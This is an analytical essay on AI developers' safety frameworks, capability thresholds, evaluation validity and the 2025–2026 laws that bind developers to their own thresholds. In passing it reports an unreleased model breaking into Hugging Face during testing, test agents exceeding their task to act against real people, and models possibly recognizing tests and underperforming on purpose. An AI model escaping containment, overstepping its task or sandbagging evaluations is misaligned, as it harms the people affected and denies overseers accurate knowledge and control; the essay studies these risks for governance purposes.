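In July 2026 Anthropic addressed the case in which AI does much of the work but the overall pace of progress stays steady. If progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at ninefold, the threshold is not met because the pace has not doubled. Anthropic reasons that AI's contribution may continue to offset a slowdown from other causes, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

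Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met this narrower threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, cites a November 10 securities filing in which the company based the determination on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on anything current models had done. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document released with the model) that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain, and Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

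Anthropic declared the threshold met before observing a doubling, relying on the word "expect" in its definition. A company trying to avoid its own threshold would have waited. It is less clear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. Some duties, such as outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, apply only when the report covers a model past the threshold, and Anthropic had just said that its newest released model had not passed it.

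On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to pause if safeguards were missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's own measures as voluntary actions.

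### May 2025: a threshold Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, under its safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model crossed the lower biology threshold. It could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised that month, allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds for the existing ASL-2 safeguards to suffice, or if it had crossed a threshold and Anthropic had put ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. Opus 4 fell between these two cases, but Anthropic had to treat a model as if it had crossed a threshold unless it could make the case that the model was far enough below it.

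This works the same way as the European presumption of systemic risk, except that the company applied it to itself. It suits cases where one possible mistake would do much more harm than the other. If Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic spent money on unnecessary filters and blocked some legitimate questions from biologists. If it was dangerous and Anthropic had released it without the filters, it could have helped someone carry out an attack.

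On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It explained that catastrophic misuse would probably involve many people who had found a way around the filters, and that only a few employees could steal the model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it.

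Anthropic's reasoning holds if a thief keeps the model, but it is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, since anyone could then run the model without filters. The timing would be a problem even if the reasoning were entirely sound. Anthropic had more than a year and a half to work out which attackers mattered, but it settled the question when it was about to need the answer. New Haven had a similar problem when it reconsidered its firefighters' exams after seeing who had passed.

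### November 2026: the higher biology threshold

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's strongest models had crossed the lower biology threshold, and the remaining question was whether they had crossed the higher one. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the company already treated that model as able to help with known weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

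To cross this threshold, a model would have to do the work of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design, check, produce and spread a new agent without recruiting any of them. The agent would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. A developer can follow the trend and prepare if each model is slightly better than the last, but earlier results give no warning if a model suddenly gains an ability that its predecessors lacked.

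The sixfold buffer was meant to address this problem. When Anthropic reported in 2024 that it could not measure the buffer, it called the risk minimal "at present" because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Two years later, the models were far stronger and the policy had no numerical margin.

The consequences of crossing the threshold had also changed. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. Only its industry-wide recommendations include the much more demanding standard, which would probably require security at the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organization RAND, enough to stop most operations by leading state hackers.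 A judgement that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold would therefore have brought some additional safeguards, but the policy would not have required Anthropic to reach that level of security before releasing the model.

### OpenAI's rewrite and the move to safety cases

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes two causes. The company had found that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyber, and during testing one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI said that the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

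The breach exposed a weakness in tying safeguards to estimates of a model's ability. A threshold can't trigger a precaution if the developer thinks the model is well below it. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as a model called Sol. The monitoring system examines every token a model processes and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold.

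On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. The framework still allowed OpenAI to develop and release the model if its safeguards were strong enough, and OpenAI later released it.

Later that month OpenAI turned to safety cases, an idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because models grow more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

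A threshold lets a developer proceed until a test shows danger, whereas a safety case would require it to justify proceeding regardless of the test results so far. Anthropic has moved in the same direction, recommending that the industry make "a strong argument" that a model will not cause catastrophe, because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models. An AI developer can fit such an argument to its model, but readers have less to check it against than they would with the long lists of required items that employers work through under the Uniform Guidelines.

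By November the new approach covered the whole life of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides it into research, use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and staff can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure measures how fast OpenAI can react, which engineers can test directly, whereas the 2023 numbers measured how close a model was to danger.

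It is still unsettled who judges the arguments in a safety case. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A safety case depends on the quality of the people who examine it, so losing a specialist team would matter more than it would with a numeric trigger, such as a doubling of compute, that anyone can check.

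### Rigidity and drift

The Uniform Guidelines kept the same text for 47 years, whereas AI developers have revised their safety frameworks often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026, and Google DeepMind issued four versions of its framework in 23 months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies. All twelve have provisions for updating their policies, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

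Drift, the opposite of the guidelines' rigidity, occurs when a threshold changes although nothing has shown that the old one was wrong. To tell drift from learning, one can ask what new evidence prompted the change, whether the developer would have accepted the same reasoning when its models were far from the threshold, and whether the change reduced its obligations.

Many of the revisions are defensible. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests after trying the shorter one, and it published its failures along with the change. A fixed list of tasks from 2023 would be useless for judging 2026 models. Some revisions also required more of the companies. Google DeepMind added lower capability levels to track and stricter security, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand outside review of a risk report.

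The changes to what a threshold requires are harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to meet it, removed the entry-level research threshold when it could barely rule out that its models had reached it, and gave up its unconditional promise to pause, citing a situation that had not arisen. Each change has a respectable argument behind it, but all three reduced what the company had to do, and two came just as its models were reaching the relevant threshold. The best reading of the record is that Anthropic learned more about how to test models while retreating from letting the results bind it.

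Competition gives the retreat a real justification, but an employer that failed the four-fifths rule could not have cited its rivals' noncompliance to lower the threshold to 70 percent. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises that framework for its thin new section on governance and its continued dependence on internal judgement.

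Under its one rule aimed at drift, Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal in its published safety roadmap less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. It has made no such promise about its capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one roadmap goal early, which was to build an automated system that would match all the participants in its public bounty program at finding ways past its biology filters.

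## 2023–2026: What capability tests measure and how they can be gamed

An employer can check whether a hiring test works by comparing new hires' scores with their job performance a year later. AI developers can't check their capability evaluations this way, because their thresholds describe catastrophes, such as a biological attack, that have not happened and that researchers could not ethically cause. Developers therefore have no direct evidence that a score predicts the harm a threshold describes, and have to rely on substitutes.

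### Four kinds of capability evaluation

The three validation methods in the Uniform Guidelines are still a useful way to sort those substitutes.

| Evaluation | What it involves | Closest validation method | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model answers questions that experts wrote | Construct | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Task suite | The model does self-contained jobs, such as fixing a bug | Content | Combining many skills over a long project |
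| Simulated network | The model carries out a whole cyberattack | Content | Usually, defenders who notice and respond |
| Trial with people | People attempt real tasks with or without the model | Criterion | The harm itself, which a safe task replaces |

A question set measures knowledge, and developers treat the score as a sign of a broader ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading AI conferences, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if the benchmark does not measure that ability. It adds that policies built on such scores may lack a sound basis.

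*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions in the standard biology benchmarks, using technical terms, yet people read the scores as predictions of how much a model would help a novice. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Albemarle's validation study had a similar defect, because the company studied experienced workers and used the results to select inexperienced ones.

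Simulated networks resemble the work sample tests that employers use. The federal agencies accepted a content study for a typing test but not for a test of a secretary's judgment, and the same distinction applies to AI capability tests. Breaking into a network is a fairly concrete skill that a simulation can sample. Anthropic's AI research threshold describes replacing a company's whole research staff, which depends heavily on judgment, so a list of research tasks is a much weaker sample of that ability.

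### A trial with 153 novices

The best criterion evidence comes from the trial that Hong and colleagues ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

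The participants attempted five tasks with a harmless virus. Together, the tasks model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, which would fall just short of the four-fifths rule, but the ratio means little with so few successes. One more success in the AI group would have raised it to 0.99.

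The groups differed more on individual tasks. For growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, and the difference was significant. The result therefore depended on which people were included, as it did with job applicants.

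When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures and completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps more often than the group without AI.

The trial shows that the models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, and it makes a very large benefit on a typical task unlikely. It does not show that the models were useless, because it had little power to detect a smaller benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and both groups fell far below that. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the three tasks, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.4-fold rise,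 from 6.6 to 9.2 percent, would require roughly 1,600 people in each group.

One of the available models was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released five weeks earlier with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model crossed its lower biology threshold. The trial is some evidence that Opus 4 was below that threshold. But the results appeared almost nine months after Anthropic had to decide, by which time it had released Claude Opus 4.6.

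The results are also hard to apply to later models. Participants struggled with the DNA task partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents, a problem better models could fix. Other difficulties came from manual work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The manual difficulties may last longer, though users will also get better at asking for help. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is even less relevant to Anthropic's higher biology threshold, which concerns well-funded teams instead of novices.

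Employers faced a milder version of this problem when they relied on another company's validation study, which the guidelines allowed only if the two jobs involved substantially the same work. Nobody has an equivalent test for deciding when a trial of one model applies to its successor.

### How fast tests wear out

A personnel test can remain useful for decades because each year's applicants are about as able as the previous year's. But AI models improve so quickly that a test can go from too hard to too easy within months, and developers may also train on its questions.

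SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, shows both effects. OpenAI created it from an older benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had checked each problem. Progress on it helped the company track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it.

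OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found that 59.4 percent of them were flawed. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The 82 flawed problems are about a sixth of the whole set. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84 percent, and the best score was already 80.9 percent.

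Models had also seen some of the answers. The problems came from public software projects, which many AI developers train on. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that all three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem descriptions word for word. Another sign was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

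OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The best models' pass rate had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80 percent of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so loose that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI's first audit was poorly suited to finding such tasks because it examined only tasks that a model had often failed.

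### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, has had to replace its cyber tests even faster. It builds "ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. The first range, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
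|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

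AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete takeover of The Last Ones, a test network. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The paper therefore concludes only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access.

The model's failure on the second range, Cooling Tower, was even harder to interpret. AISI had designed that range to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through first, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack the equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the range the following month.

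Having so few runs also makes models hard to compare. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, although only Anthropic had treated its model as an emergency. On The Last Ones, the newer Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a difference of only about 1.3 standard deviations.

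AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to test whether a model could find its own way into a network where nobody had planted a route. Both models did so in every run they completed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," and reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50.

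AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical cyber threshold. But the threshold refers to many well-protected systems, while Zero Energy is a single network without active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The main reason to think the results generalize is that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Those abilities should be useful against other networks too.

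One model never succeeded at Zero Energy and the next two always did, so the test cannot show how far the Astra models exceed its level of difficulty. A test with graded difficulty can measure that gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges in one suite, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones.

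Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI gave AI agents internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026 it reported that agents had gone beyond their task and used this access to take sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest evaluations, then restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. These changes made the tests safer but somewhat less like real attacks.

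### Gaming by developers

Under the four-fifths rule, employers always gained by raising their impact ratio. An AI developer, however, wants a high score on a coding benchmark, to attract customers, but a low score on a weapons test, so that it can release the model without more safeguards. A score that is too low is much easier to get than one that is too high, because a strong model will do badly if the tester makes little effort.

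A tester's effort can determine the result. For its suite of shorter cyber tasks, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time but sometimes failed the sixth. Without the limit, it solved all six every time. AISI acknowledges that its limit understates what models can do. A developer could set a similar limit to save money or to stay below a threshold, and readers could not tell which from the published score.

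A developer that tests an early version of a model and releases a later one may report a score that was accurate for the early version but is already out of date. The newer version of Mythos Preview, for example, had twice the earlier version's success rate on The Last Ones. Developers also choose which tests to run and which results to publish. New York City's hiring law left employers similar discretion, and auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private.

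None of this shows that a developer has deliberately sought a low score. When Anthropic tested models without some basic techniques for drawing out their abilities, it disclosed the lapse itself. But if a company reports only a score, outsiders can't tell whether a low result reflects the model's limited abilities or inadequate testing.

### Training that fits the test

Training can raise a model's score more than its ability, even when nobody intends it. The models that recited SWE-bench solutions had probably learned them from ordinary public data. Testers can detect an inflated score by giving the model new problems of the same kind, since a sharp drop shows that it had learned the original test.

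Preparing for a test can improve the skills it is meant to measure. Much of what Frank Ricci learned while studying for New Haven's lieutenant exam was probably useful to a lieutenant, and a model that practises on many software problems becomes better at software. Preparation becomes gaming when the model learns answers that work only on the test.

For dangerous abilities, a test that understates what a model can do is more worrying than one that overstates it. A developer could train a model to refuse or fail the kinds of questions the developer expects in an evaluation, while the model still gives useful answers to closely related questions. The low score would then depend more on the test's wording than on the model's abilities.

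### Models that recognize a test

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever its grader approves, so a model could learn to behave differently when there are signs that it is being graded. Good behaviour in a test would then be weak evidence of good behaviour in use. In capability evaluations, the danger is that a model does worse than it could, so a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it has the ability but did not use it.

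Employment testing offers little help with deliberate underperformance. Job applicants can exaggerate in an interview or on a personality questionnaire, but they can't fake knowledge of arrest procedure on a sergeants' exam. They could hide what they know, but they have no reason to, because a low score would keep them from getting the job. On a test for dangerous abilities, a low score clears the model for release, which creates an incentive to underperform.

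This makes success much stronger evidence than failure. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy twelve times, so it must have the ability to do it, whatever it recognized about its surroundings. GPT-5.6 Sol probably failed because it lacks the ability, since it is much weaker in other tests, but its failures alone could not prove that.

### Remedies

Outside testing addresses the developer's conflict of interest. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court was wary of a validation study run by the company's own officials, and New York City later required independent audits of hiring tools. But employers there commissioned the audits, and researchers found no published report of one prominent auditor failing a tool. AISI is more independent because the British government runs it, but it still needs developers' cooperation to test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra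 in November.

Governments can also share this work. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint report by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, on a Chinese model. Their tests included a benchmark for turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

Keeping test problems private makes it harder to train models on the answers. After its two audits, OpenAI called for experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing models, and for testers to keep at least some of them private. Employers have long kept promotion exams secret for the same reason. But outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. One in six problems in SWE-bench Verified was broken even after expert review, and a private benchmark could be just as bad without anyone outside knowing. The Uniform Guidelines dealt with this by requiring employers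 to document in detail how they had validated their tests, in a report that investigators could examine, but AI developers have no common equivalent.

A margin for error allows for the imprecision of any score. Employers who grouped similar scores into bands calculated the width of each band from the test's measurement error, and AI testers can do a similar calculation. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent, so a developer with a 50 percent threshold could not conclude that the model was below it. More runs would narrow the range.

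Besides chance error, a margin has to cover capabilities that testers missed through too little effort and the progress a model will make before its next test. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on were well ahead of that trend. At the estimated pace, a developer that set its limit at half the dangerous level would use up its margin in less than five months. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because it could not measure one with confidence.

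Counting partial progress would give earlier warning than counting complete successes. Before any model had finished The Last Ones, AISI could measure how many of its 32 steps each model completed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In the novice trial, step counts also showed an advantage that completion rates did not.

When tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can assume as a precaution that it has, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A developer that must add safeguards unless it can show that the model is safe has a reason to pay for better tests, whereas poor tests favour a developer that may go ahead unless a test proves the model dangerous. *Griggs* placed a similar burden on employers, who had to show that a test was related to the job once it had excluded many Black applicants.

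A developer can add the required safeguards as a precaution without finding out what its model can do, just as an employer could even out its hiring numbers without learning whether its test worked. The developer would then know little about how much harm to expect if the safeguards failed. A developer will also take this precaution only if it has some doubt about the model. OpenAI was confident enough about the model that broke into Hugging Face to leave it unmonitored.

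## 2025–2026: Laws that bind developers to their own thresholds

When Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was following its own policy, and no American AI law would have penalized it for ignoring that policy. California's SB 53 changed this on January 1, 2026. A large developer must now write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. The same duty starts in New York in January 2027 and in Illinois in January 2028.

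These laws make a developer's promises enforceable but let the developer decide what to promise. If Congress had taken this approach to employment discrimination, each employer would choose and publish its own minimum impact ratio and pay a fine for falling below it.

### What each law requires

The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the developer's safeguards, its security, its internal use of unreleased models, and how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds. The act itself defines the harm that frameworks must address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying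 out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

But the act doesn't set a capability level at which a developer has to do anything. A company could promise stronger safeguards only for a model that can build a biological weapon without human help, and its framework would still cover the required subject.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 dropped the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that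 New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The main difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write its own rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Davis Polk notes that this office and the attorney general share enforcement.

Illinois SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The bill follows the same template and adds an annual independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this addition as a shift from transparency to verification. The Illinois General Assembly's text lets the auditor read unredacted documents and requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and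 the fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

The European Union also has developers set their own thresholds. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so. A provider that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to define risk tiers for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be above the model's present level. The provider must also leave a safety margin, but the code does not specify where to set the tiers or how wide the margin should be.

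Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the act, and the Commission takes the signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, Code of Practice |
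|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | On signing; the Commission could enforce the act from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | Framework, and risk summaries at each release | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries where needed; full documents go to the Commission |
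| Who sets the thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, within the code's rules |
| Who checks | Attorney general | Financial services office and attorney general | Independent auditor and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

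### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such assignments in the documents for the next three releases, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra in September. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.

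OpenAI had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra a Critical rating for cyberattacks. But that framework has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so one of the four promised assessments seems to be missing. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

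OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That would not fully answer the complaint, because SB 53 requires a large developer, when it releases a model, to summarize the assessments it made under its framework. It is also unclear which document the law requires OpenAI to follow. The act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which could describe both documents. If only the newer one counts, a company can keep one set of thresholds for regulators and another for its own decisions.

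If a court counted each release as one violation and imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million. A finding against the company would affect its reputation more than its finances. Other developers would also learn to promise less. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that under the law it's "totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

### Loosening a threshold a month before release

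Suppose a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model correctly answers 60 percent of a set of virology questions. The developer's new model scores 65 percent. On June 1 the developer raises the threshold to 75 percent, and on July 1 it releases the model with ordinary safeguards.

California's SB 53 requires the company to publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days of a "material modification". DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act does not define the phrase, but a change that determines which safeguards a model gets would probably count as one. The deadline is July 1, so the public might learn of the change on the day of the release. If the company had made the change on June 15, it could have published its justification two weeks after the release. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Opus 4. If SB 53 had applied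 then, Anthropic could have waited until 22 days after the release to give its reasons.

By July 1, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results, but it does not have to mention that the model would have failed under the old threshold.

Loosening the threshold does not violate SB 53. The company would risk a penalty if it missed the deadline or gave a materially misleading reason, such as citing new research when its emails showed that it was trying to avoid delaying the release. The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the attorney general would need evidence from inside the company. Employees could provide that evidence, since the act protects those who report violations.

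The old framework still applies to what the company did before June 1. If it required the stronger safeguards for internal use, and staff used the model in May without them, the company had already broken its own rules. The same is true if the framework required a board vote before any change and the company skipped the vote, a risk that a company can avoid by leaving that requirement out of its framework.

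From 2027, New York will require the same disclosures. Its new office might require more by rule, perhaps including notice before a release. From 2028, developers covered by the Illinois law will also be audited, and the auditor must describe any material deviation from the law and the developer's reasons for it. But a change that the developer published and justified on time is not a deviation, so the auditor would have no duty to object. Because the audit is annual, the report could also arrive months after the release.

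A company that had signed the European code would have to send its revised framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, with a log of what changed and why. The office could ask whether the new threshold keeps the risk acceptable, because the AI Act requires the provider to reduce systemic risk regardless of its framework. Of the four regimes, only the European one clearly allows a penalty for setting the threshold too high. A developer with $10 billion in turnover would risk penalties of up to $300 million in Europe and up to $1 million per violation in California.

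### How far the thresholds have hardened

By one test, a threshold has hardened if it would still decide the outcome despite a good argument from the developer against it. The 10^26 threshold meets this test because the state laws make no exception for harmless models. A capability threshold in a developer's framework meets it only until the developer rewrites the threshold. The developer cannot excuse a breach by arguing that the threshold was too cautious, but it can adopt a looser one for the next model.

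The four-fifths rule had the opposite weakness. The agencies left the number alone for decades, but a judge could disregard it.

Courts could give the AI thresholds more legal force in lawsuits over actual harm. If someone used a model to make a weapon and a victim's family sued the developer for negligence, the court would have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. SB 53 and SB 315 add to a developer's duties under other law rather than replacing them, so complying with either act would not block the suit. The family's lawyers could also quote SB 53's opening findings, in which California's legislature calls frameworks "an industry best practice" and links public safety to developers "taking due care".

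California courts already let juries consider a defendant's own safety rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the state's supreme court treated the police department's driving instructions as admissible evidence of what due care required. Such rules do not settle the case, but a judge deciding whether a developer tested its model adequately might have little other evidence to rely on.

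In *Griggs* and *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court relied on guidelines from the EEOC, the agency that enforced the law. Courts have less reason to defer to a safety framework, since the defendant wrote it. If a court treated compliance with the framework as proof of reasonable care, the developer would in effect have set the legal standard for its own case.

A court could guard against this by comparing the framework with those of other developers, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most tugs at the time lacked them. Holding developers strictly to their own frameworks carries a different risk, because the company with the most demanding framework would be the easiest to sue.

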